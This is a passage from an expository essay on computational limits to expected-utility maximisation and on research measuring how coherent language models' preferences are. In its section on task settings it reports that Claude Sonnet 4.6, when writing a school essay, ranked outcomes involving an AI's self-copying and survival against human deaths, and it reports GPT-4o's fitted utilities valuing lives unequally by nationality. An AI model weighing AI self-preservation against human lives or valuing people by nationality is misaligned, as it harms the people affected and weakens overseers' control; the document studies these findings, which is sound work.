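An investor who cares only about total income has a symmetric goal, because a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. Her utility is f(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) for some function f. If f is a straight line, she is risk-neutral, meaning she wants the highest average income, and she can get it by taking the option with the highest average in each decision.

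Most investors prefer to avoid risk. Suppose an investor's utility f is the square root of her total income, so that $100 is worth 10 to her and $50 is worth about 7.1. An extra $50 is then worth 7.1 if her other assets pay nothing, but only 2.9 if they have already paid $50. The value of an asset to her therefore depends on what her other assets pay in the same circumstances, and a sum of separate terms for each asset cannot represent this. By Theorem 1, if P and NP differ, no tractable method maximises her expected utility in every case. An investor who cares only about total income and is limited to tractable methods must then either be neutral towards risk or sometimes fail to maximise expected utility.

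She could stay consistent by maximising the sum of the square roots of her income from each asset. That function is separable and easy to maximise. But it assigns 14.1 to $50 from each of two assets and 10 to $100 from one of them, although the total income is the same. Her choices would satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory while serving a goal that is not hers.

### The trilemma

To see how much this substitute goal would cost her, suppose she makes 98 decisions, each between a shared bet and a separate bet. The shared bet pays $1 if an event with a 2 per cent chance happens, and this event is the same in all 98 decisions. The separate bet pays $1 if an event with a 1 per cent chance happens, and this event is different in each decision. Exactly one of these 99 events will happen.

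In any single decision, the shared bet is twice as good as a separate one, so a narrow bracketer chooses it every time. She then has a 2 per cent chance of $98 and a 98 per cent chance of nothing. If she values total income at its square root, this is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. If she had taken one shared bet and 97 separate ones, she would have had a 99 per cent chance of $1, worth 0.99. Bracketing therefore gives her about a fifth of the value she could have had. With 9,998 decisions of the same kind, it would give her about a fiftieth.

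A simple shortcut, called a greedy algorithm, does much better here. The investor takes the decisions in order and each time picks the option that adds most to what she has already chosen, ignoring later decisions. She starts with the shared bet, which is worth 0.02, while the separate bet is worth 0.01. In the next decision, another shared bet would only turn $1 into $2 on the same event, which adds about 0.008, so she takes the separate bet. She takes the separate bet in every later decision too, and ends up with the best combination.

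The shortcut can also go wrong. Suppose Ann's train would get through on 51 days in 100 and her coach on the other 49, while Bob can only take the train. An office that booked greedily, starting with Ann, would send her by train because it is more reliable. Bob's ticket would then add nothing, and someone would arrive on only 51 days in 100. If Ann took the coach instead, someone would arrive every day. For goals with diminishing returns, where more is never worse, Camara proves that the greedy algorithm always gets at least half the best possible payoff, so this example is close to the worst case.

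No utility function of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern described fits the greedy algorithm, because the smallest advantage in an early decision counts for more than any advantage in a later one. This breaks the continuity axiom. Camara's Theorem 4 states the general problem as a trilemma. For many goals, no way of choosing has all three of these properties:

- It is tractable.
- It satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
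- It guarantees some fixed share of the best possible payoff, however many decisions there are.

The proof covers symmetric goals that always increase but whose value rises much more slowly than the number of good outcomes, such as the square root of total income. The investor can keep her choices tractable and consistent by bracketing if she gives up the guarantee, or keep them tractable and be sure of half the best possible value if she gives up the axioms.

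She can do better still by working out both the bracketed choice and the greedy one, then taking whichever serves her real goal better. She then never does worse than a bracketer and always gets at least half the best possible payoff. But she will seem to follow different utility functions on different menus, and her choices can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Her goal stays the same even though she no longer appears to maximise it, so an observer would be wrong to take these violations as evidence that she had no stable goal. Like the program that learned to use decoys, an agent with limited computation may serve its goal better by making choices that look inconsistent.

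### The refuted hypothesis

Camara's results rest on different unproved assumptions, and one of these turned out to be false in October 2026:

| Result | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1: symmetric goals must be separable to be tractable | P and NP are different | Unproved, widely believed |
| Theorem 2: a similar limit for goals that are not symmetric | Non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
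| Theorem 3: goals within that limit are tractable | None | Not needed |
| Theorem 4: the trilemma | No polynomial-time method solves every problem in NP, even with advice | Unproved, stronger than P ≠ NP |

Advice, in the table, means a crib sheet of moderate length that the computer may use for all problems of a given size.

Theorem 2 is about goals like those of someone deciding where to live and what to buy. Snow boots are worth more to her in Chicago, and petrol is worth more in Los Angeles, so her goal isn't separable. It is still easy to pursue, because she can plan her purchases for each city in turn and then compare the cities. With ten cities and thirty yes-or-no purchases, she evaluates 600 options instead of more than ten billion combinations. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

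He draws a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two that the utility function cannot separate. He then looks for the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, allowing neighbouring points to merge. The goal is tractable on menus like these if that group grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions (Theorem 3), and intractable if it grows any faster (Theorem 2).

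To prove Theorem 2, Camara assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of three-part conditions can all hold at once. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its own AI, that solves 3-SAT faster than this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Anthropic model had found ten days earlier. Camara's version of the hypothesis also rules out fast algorithms that use advice, so a fast algorithm that needs none refutes it too.

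Theorem 2 still follows from its assumption, but because that assumption is false, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), refuting the hypothesis does not make the results that depended on it false. Another result in Camara's paper still supports much of the conclusion. It shows that the goal is intractable, under the same assumption as the trilemma, if the largest linked group grows as fast as some power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. This leaves open the cases where the group grows faster than the logarithm of that number but slower than any power of it.

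One step in Camara's written proof of the trilemma cites Theorem 2, but the surviving result can replace it there. The guaranteed share of the best payoff still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, though perhaps more slowly than he calculated. Theorem 1 never depended on the hypothesis. Neither of the new algorithms solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, so the assumptions behind Theorems 1 and 4 are unaffected.

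Investors don't have a new tool either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm improves on exhaustive search. The fastest version does so only for problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it tries every possibility on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

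### Worst cases and ordinary decisions

Szeider's calculation is also a reason for caution about the theorems that survive. They too describe what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, and they imply nothing definite about an investor with thirty assets. Camara acknowledges that they cannot show that anyone will choose badly from a particular menu. A program could store the best choice for that menu, or for any finite number of menus, and use some tractable rule for the rest.

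The theorems also concern worst cases. The office's bookings are hard to optimise because each disruption can link any two people in any way, and the investor's 98 bets lose her so much because they were designed to make bracketing costly. Ordinary decisions may be far easier to make well. In Ellis and Freeman's shopping round, bracketing cost about 9 per cent of the best payment, not 80 per cent, and many decisions in daily life hardly affect one another.

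Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, answers the objection about worst cases with an example. Suppose a method finds the best choice within a minute for 99 per cent of menus but needs a year for the rest. If it hadn't finished after a minute, a sensible person would stop and settle for something acceptable. Her choices would be tractable and nearly always the best available, but she would not count as maximising expected utility, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that people who dislike worst-case analysis should loosen the definition of rationality rather than that of tractability. This seems right. His theorems are a strong argument against requiring perfect coherence over every possible menu, but they leave open whether an agent could be coherent over nearly all the menus it meets.

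Economists have often defended utility theory by saying that people need not calculate anything, so long as they choose as if they were maximising utility. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, reply that someone whose choices always match the answers to a hard problem has solved that problem, however they did it. The same reply answers the objection that people are not Turing machines. If a person could reliably make the bookings for the office, computer scientists could get her to solve their logic puzzles by presenting them as bookings. The limit holds for any algorithm, so it applies to machines as much as to people.

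It is less clear that computational limits explain why people bracket. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had four combinations to consider, and the investors with 10 and 16 tokens had 187. Exponential growth is not an obstacle in problems this small, and some participants solved them. Perhaps people bring a habit into the laboratory that they need elsewhere. An American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items, too many for a shopper to consider how each purchase affects every other. Narrow bracketing would then be a sensible general policy that goes wrong on small, tightly linked problems. But the experimental results would look the same if people simply did not realise that combining the pages could earn them more.

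The two explanations predict different responses to help. If difficulty is the obstacle, people should choose well once someone combines the options for them, as all 86 students did with the combined gambles. If they do not see why the link matters, showing them both parts should change little, as Ellis and Freeman found. Both explanations may be true of the same person. Either way, her goal can be steady even though her separate choices do not add up to the best way of pursuing it. An observer can check this by combining the options for her and seeing which combination she chooses.

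## Language models choosing between pairs of outcomes

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It can answer thousands of questions about its preferences without remembering its earlier answers, so researchers can search its choices for contradictions far more thoroughly than they could a person's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, in February 2025. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. For each pair, the model had to choose by answering only "A" or "B".

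Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had not yet compared often. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

### A mean and a spread for each outcome

A model that chooses the kayak over a horse in 14 of 20 trials has no fixed ranking of the two, so an ordinary utility function cannot describe its choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μₓ and a spread σₓ. On each occasion the chooser draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and takes the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

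P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and the horse has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.5 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the kayak over the horse with probability Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent of the time. If a coffee mug has a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose the kayak over the mug 93 per cent of the time and the horse over the mug 81 per cent of the time.

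The formula allows choices to vary a lot between trials, but it rules out some patterns. An outcome wins more than half the time only if its mean is higher, so three outcomes cannot form a cycle in which each usually beats the next. The fitted numbers also imply a probability for each pair that the researchers left out of the fitting, and those predictions can be wrong.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The fit tended to be better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (a correlation of 0.76). Cycles also became rarer as scores rose. They occurred in less than 1 per cent of trios for the largest models, compared with the quarter expected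 if a chooser tossed a coin for every pair.

The fitted utilities also partly predicted models' answers outside the forced choice. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman tried using the utilities to motivate models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), they found no reliable effect on how well the models performed.

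Wang and colleagues tested whether coherence still rises with capability when a choice has consequences. They made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, which creates cycles by itself. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks taken from people's jobs, the trend nearly disappeared once the biased models were excluded. So part of the apparent rise in coherence is a decline in position bias.

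### Wording and order

If a model's ranking changed whenever someone rephrased the question, it would be no use for prediction. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini with several kinds of change:

- translations into six other languages
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
- different phrasings of the question
- different labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue"
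- a long software-repair log placed before the question

The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so it can stay high even when many close pairs switch order. Every version also had the model choose which of two outcomes it would prefer. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model might deny valuing one country's people more if someone asked it directly.

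The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". They averaged over the two orders, so a model that answered "A" both times counted as split 50–50, and found that the utilities then fitted much better.

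The travel assistant that buys the first acceptable ticket on the list would give the same answers, though, because it never compares the tickets, not because it is indifferent between them. One check is to offer the same option under both labels. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster require a consistent model to choose each label half the time when the options are identical. This check would reveal a bias towards one position, but it wouldn't show whether the bias also affects choices between different options. Another check is to improve one of the options slightly, which should end any real indifference.

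### Ladders of better and worse versions

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test around improvements of this kind. They turned some of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* into ladders of seven versions each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about receiving a generator, for example, might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. They paired every version with the same 30 other outcomes and ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order.

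Suppose a model chooses the ordinary generator over a kayak in 12 trials out of 20. It should choose a better generator over the same kayak at least 12 times. If it does so only 10 times, the improvement has made the generator less attractive. The seven win rates against one rival form a curve, and Ajayi and colleagues count a curve as in order only if it never falls from one version to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model produces 3,000 curves. Some models took the test both with and without reasoning, which means writing out their thinking before they answer:

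| Model | Curves in order without reasoning | Curves in order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. Even with reasoning, it scored slightly lower than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did without it (60.0 per cent). These results are evidence against the idea that coherence simply increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. That holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning made little difference to two of the other models in the table and lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

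The measure is strict because a curve has six steps and fails if it dips at any of them, however slightly. If each step had an independent 14 per cent chance of a dip, only about 40 per cent of curves would be in order, which is close to GPT-5.4's score without reasoning. GLM-4.5, before its training as an assistant, had 10.1 per cent of its curves in order. Ajayi and colleagues read that model's probabilities directly instead of counting its choices, so even a tiny dip would register.

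Strict ordering is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that chose the kayak over every generator, however good, would have a perfectly ordered curve for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but on average its win rate hardly rose from the worst versions to the best. Some of its success may therefore come from choices that the improvements were too small to change.

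Ajayi and colleagues' other measures show that most models do respond to the improvements. They fitted each curve with the closest curve that never falls, which on average accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates. Using a statistical test, they found a rising trend in 77 per cent of cases. They also used a version's place on its ladder to predict choices they had held back. When they compared a trial that the ladder outcome won with one that it lost, the predicted probability of winning was higher for the win 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent after they shuffled the places on the ladder. In all three GPT-5.4 models, more curves were in order with reasoning, but fewer had a significant trend. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves.

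### Ladders that models built and checked

An out-of-order curve is evidence of incoherence only if the higher versions are actually better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, each with seven versions. Human reviewers then marked 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146 by choosing between pairs of versions, arguing for and against each step, and sorting the versions from a shuffled list. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 ladders that passed every check.

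The ladders therefore show the orderings on which two language models' choices matched, and one of those models then took the test and came first. People might order some ladders differently. Almost a third concern American politics and policy, where a stronger version of a measure can easily seem to go too far. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that neighbouring versions may sometimes be too similar for a model to tell apart, and propose comparing the ladders with human judgements.

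The models' own choices answer much of this objection. When Ajayi and colleagues offered GPT-5.4 two versions from the same ladder, it chose the higher one 99 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning. This suggests that it prefers the better generator to the ordinary one. If it also chooses the ordinary generator over the kayak, and the kayak over the better generator, its preferences form a cycle, whether or not people would agree with the ladder. The earlier count of cycles could easily miss this one, because trios drawn at random from 500 outcomes would hardly ever include two versions of the same thing.

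Comparisons between topics are much less reliable. Without reasoning, models kept an average of 68 per cent of curves in order for life and species, but only 40 per cent for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion in their training text. But the final set has one ladder about religion and four about life and species, so a few awkward sentences could explain the difference.

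### Dollar values

Ajayi and colleagues could tell which way a win rate should move but not how far. With prices, researchers can also check the amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wanted in a flight, a flat or a hotel room. They then asked for dollar amounts in two ways. In the first, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In the second, they presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

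The answers to the first question determine what the answer to the second should be. Suppose a model says a slow flight is worth $300 to someone and a fast one $380, and the airline charges $250 and $310. The slow flight would leave the person $50 better off and the fast one $70, so the fast one could cost $20 more before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $60 when asked directly for that amount, no single set of values fits all its answers.

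Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and looked for the values that best fitted the average answers. They let each item have any value, so a failure could not come from a wrong assumption about how people weigh speed or comfort. Each model took nine tests, using three descriptions of a person for each of three kinds of purchase. Five of the models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

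The typical error left after the best fit was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels, though the hotel test used only three rooms and so isn't closely comparable. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons. A program relying on these answers would therefore sometimes book a different flight because of which kind of question it asked.

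These models were estimating what somebody else wanted, so the results concern their judgement of another person's goals more than any goals of their own. People are also inconsistent between pricing options and choosing between them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models are less consistent than people.

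### A good fit with many reversals

A single ranking can predict nine in ten choices even when thousands of choices contradict it. Suppose a chooser ranks 500 outcomes and follows the ranking whenever two outcomes are more than 50 places apart, but tosses a coin when they are closer. About 19 per cent of pairs are that close, and the ranking gets half of those right by luck, so it predicts 90 per cent of all choices, which is nearly as good as the fit for GPT-4o. Yet if seven versions of a generator and a kayak all lay within one stretch of 50 places, the rate at which the generator beat the kayak would rise and fall at random from one version to the next.

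The result depends on which failures a measure counts. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the smallest number of choices one would have to discard for the rest to fit a single ranking. For the chooser in this example, discarding fewer than one in ten would be enough, even though few of its ladders would be in order.

GPT-5.4 almost always picks the better of two versions of an outcome when they are presented together. Its choices stop following that order only when each version is compared with an unrelated outcome. Random choice between close outcomes therefore cannot fully explain the ladder results. The pattern resembles Vlaev's account of people as better at comparing things than at judging absolute amounts.

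Averaging can also make choices look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs broke seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model took 12 tests, using six sets of stories in two presentation orders. In 60 per cent of the 60 tests, one ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. The model gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 13 per cent of the tests.

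When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 tests, four of the five models showed a tidy ranking of wrongs, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the 12 individual rankings. In one set of stories, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, but as the second least bad when the order of the options was reversed. A bias towards whichever option came first could cause such a change, and averaging would hide it. *Utility Engineering* also averaged over order, but not over different stories, so the problem only partly applies to it. Wasson and colleagues also read the models' answers before any reasoning, which may make the models look less consistent than they would be in use.

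Alternatively, a language model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose it ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. Each ranking is consistent, but the overall choices form a cycle, as majority votes can in an election. The Thurstonian model cannot represent this because it draws each outcome's utility independently, while a change of ranking moves many outcomes at once.

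Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures of rankings in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. Even with the wording and order fixed, their choices were more inconsistent than one noisy ranking should produce. The test assumes equally large noise for every option, so the method in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise vary between options, could account for some of the excess. It could not account for a cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. That model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

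A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one. For the car accidents, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb competing values from the many people who wrote their training text. Yet OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings for city populations, where there is one right answer, so some of the extra rankings must reflect different errors rather than different values. In either case, a utility function fitted to a model's average choices may not match any of the rankings behind its individual answers.

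## The same language model in different tasks

*Utility Engineering* varied the language, spelling and phrasing of its questions, but the model's only task was to answer them. People mostly use language models for other tasks, such as writing an article or planning a trip, and the model makes choices along the way. Suppose the travel assistant also writes posts for the office's website. If it praises the fast train in a post and books the slow one an hour later, its preference may have reversed because the task changed.

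In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in more than 1.2 million paired choices by five models. They asked the same questions in five settings. In the neutral setting, the model saw only the question. In the other four, they told it in an opening line that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary), and in a closing line to reason within that piece of writing. The model could write a few hundred words before it had to choose one of the two options.

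### Fifteen countries in five settings

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country had better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, had more factual answers. Each model judged every pair 20 times in each order and in each setting. Trhlik and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the answers because they changed when the order of the countries was swapped.

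They then tested, for each pair of settings, whether a model ranked the countries differently in one than in the other. Five models, six questions and ten pairs of settings gave 300 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 37 per cent of them, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The share was 40 per cent for questions of taste and 31 per cent for factual questions.

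Compared with its own average, every model shifted towards ranking countries of the Global South higher when writing a vlog and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral setting. On matters of taste, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B placed the Southern countries an average of 2.7 places below the Northern ones in the neutral setting, but only 0.7 places below in the vlog. On the factual questions, it ranked all seven Northern countries above all eight Southern ones in every setting.

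Trhlik and colleagues used the same model to compare the effect of changing the task with the effects of two incidental changes. Changing the task produced a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rewording the instructions did so in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, did so in 5 per cent. However, the rewording was mild, such as replacing "You are writing a reddit post" with "You are composing a reddit post", and a bolder paraphrase might have changed the rankings more.

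### Lives, debts and dollars

The second experiment used 50 outcomes adapted from *Utility Engineering*, including receiving or owing sums of money, saving animals, averting a death in one of seven regions, and shutting down an AI. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities to each language model's choices in each setting, using the same kind of statistical model, with a mean and a spread for every outcome.

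The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across settings. The rankings from any two settings correlated at 0.96 on average, because models put nuclear war near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top whatever they were writing. The changes came within categories, especially human lives, animals and the AI's own survival, and 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings.

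One change in the rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, is directly relevant to safety. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings.

Exchange rates changed more than rankings did. An exchange rate here is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" assigned a utility of zero. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2, the rate is 1.5. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate in the five settings by the lowest. The median of these ratios, averaged over the models, was 2.47. The rate between money and a human life typically changed by a factor of 1.89.

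| Model | Country comparisons that shifted | Outcome comparisons that shifted | Average places moved, out of 50 | Median change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

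The factor of 2.47 compares the highest and lowest rates across five settings, and noise alone would produce some gap between them. The typical change between two randomly chosen settings was 1.55-fold. Ratios are also sensitive to small changes when a utility is close to zero. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the rate, although the outcome is barely more valuable. Trhlik and colleagues measured the effects of paraphrase and temperature only on the country rankings, so it is unclear how much of the change in exchange rates is noise.

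The length of the reasoning also mattered. When Qwen answered at once, as the models in *Utility Engineering* did, its median exchange rate changed only 1.36-fold, and fewer of its outcomes moved. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern on countries, where 41 of 60 comparisons were significant when it answered at once, perhaps because its answers were then less noisy. So the task affects choices even when the model answers without writing out its reasoning, but writing an argument in the style of a Reddit post seems to shift some choices further.

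Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted most on three of the four measures in the table, though its outcomes moved fewer places on average than those of three other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, shifted least on the same three measures. Trhlik and colleagues think that sensitivity to context may grow with capability, but five models are weak evidence for such a trend. Claude's more consistent choices may also explain part of the difference, because consistency makes small shifts easier to detect. In the neutral setting, Claude kept to its choice of country after a swap in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

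### Writing for someone else

A speechwriter can praise low taxes for one client and high taxes for another without changing her mind about taxes, because her goal is to write good speeches. A model writing a vlog script may be in the same position, since someone else will read the words aloud as their own. The instructions asked which country "you" prefer, and in a script it is hard to tell who "you" refers to. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

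In some of the results, Claude seems to adapt to its audience as a writer would. In Reddit posts, it gave more weight than usual to outcomes in which "you" owe somebody money, and it became more favourable to a crash in American house prices. A large debt makes a better story than a small windfall, and many Reddit users might welcome cheaper houses. The factual questions partly fit this explanation. A change of audience should not affect which country has the higher life expectancy, and the gap between North and South moved by only 0.4 places on these questions, compared with 1.9 on matters of taste. But nearly a third of the factual comparisons shifted. Claude's ranking of countries by democracy differed between settings in eight comparisons out of ten, and it is hard to see why serving the user would require that.

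The explanation could also be empty. If anything a model picks for a vlog counts as what the vlog needed, the goal of "doing the task well" fits every possible result, like the utility function that gives a 1 to whatever the system does next. To make the goal testable, a researcher could, before looking at the model's choices, ask regular vlog viewers which country would make the better script. If their answers predicted the shifts, one goal would explain choices that otherwise look like five sets of preferences. Nobody seems to have run this test on Trhlik and colleagues' data.

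The neutral setting, a bare question with no task around it, may be one more kind of writing, perhaps closest to an exam, rather than a direct view of the model's own preferences. The models' reasoning there was more formal than in the vlog and more hedged than in any other setting, and only the Reddit utilities were further from those of the other settings. The neutral setting is still better evidence about the model than the vlog in one respect, because no user is going to put their name to the answer.

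### Many characters or one

Researchers disagree about how to explain these shifts. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a system that plays characters, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers truthfully about it. A language model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having fixed an object, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. By analogy, the model may have no ranking of countries until the task calls up a character who has one. The vlogger and the essayist would each have preferences, but the model would have no further set of its own.

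Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this view. Models first learn to predict text by people with very different values, including Reddit users, who are far from representative of the public. Developers then train the models to behave as assistants, but Trhlik and colleagues cite research suggesting that this mostly changes the style of their answers and leaves much of the earlier variety in place.

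On the other view, the second stage gives the model a stable character, the assistant, which writes vlogs much as a novelist writes villains. *Utility Engineering* is closer to this view because it attributes one value system to each model. The correlation of 0.96 between settings supports it. So does a smaller experiment in which Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write essays, articles and scripts on 100 topics, then used automatic classifiers to score the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking on each trait changed between settings, but their scores barely did. In each setting, a model's average score on a trait was typically within 0.3 percentage points of the average for reference texts on the same topics. Either the models write in much the same manner in every setting, or the classifiers were too insensitive to detect the differences.

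A model may also keep its priorities when the subject changes but the task does not. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, for men, for women, on careers and on friendship. In a typical dilemma, someone was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. In all four forums, the three models favoured options that served exploration and growth over options that served kindness and connection. The conflicts differed between forums, so a model with no lasting priorities could easily have leaned one way on careers and another on friendship. However, the models only had to pick an option, so the results don't show whether they would keep these priorities when writing as somebody else.

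All five models shift in the same direction, which Trhlik and colleagues take as a sign that the shifts come from the text on which the models first trained. But stable assistants that had learned from that text what vlogs sound like would also shift in the same direction, because they would be imitating the same vlogs.

Three kinds of experiment could separate the two views better:

- Take the choice out of the text. When the model has finished its vlog, let it send a donation to one of two countries, on the understanding that the script will not mention it. A stable character should return to its own ranking. If the donation follows the script, the vlogger is still choosing.
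- Predict a new setting. Fit one ranking with a simple adjustment for the audience to four of the settings, then use it to predict close choices in a fifth. A stable character should allow this, whereas with separate characters the first four would reveal little about the next.
- Look for limits that hold in every role. A model could write the part of a swindler and, in the same session, handle a customer's refund. If it has a character beneath its roles, the refund should be honest.

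The present evidence supports each view for a different kind of choice. One ranking is enough to predict how a model will choose between a cured disease and a small debt, whatever it is writing. To predict how it will choose between two regions or two animals, an observer has to know the task. People's behaviour also varies with the situation, but the if-then patterns linking situation to behaviour can be stable. Nobody has yet shown that a single goal, such as serving the user, produces the models' pattern of choices.

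### Ratings, choices and free answers

A model may also respond differently when answering a question about values than when making a choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) borrow the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. They define a model's stated preferences as the principles it endorses in reply to a general question, and its revealed preferences as its decisions in concrete scenarios. In one comparison, they first asked a model whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told it that it controlled a trolley heading for five people.

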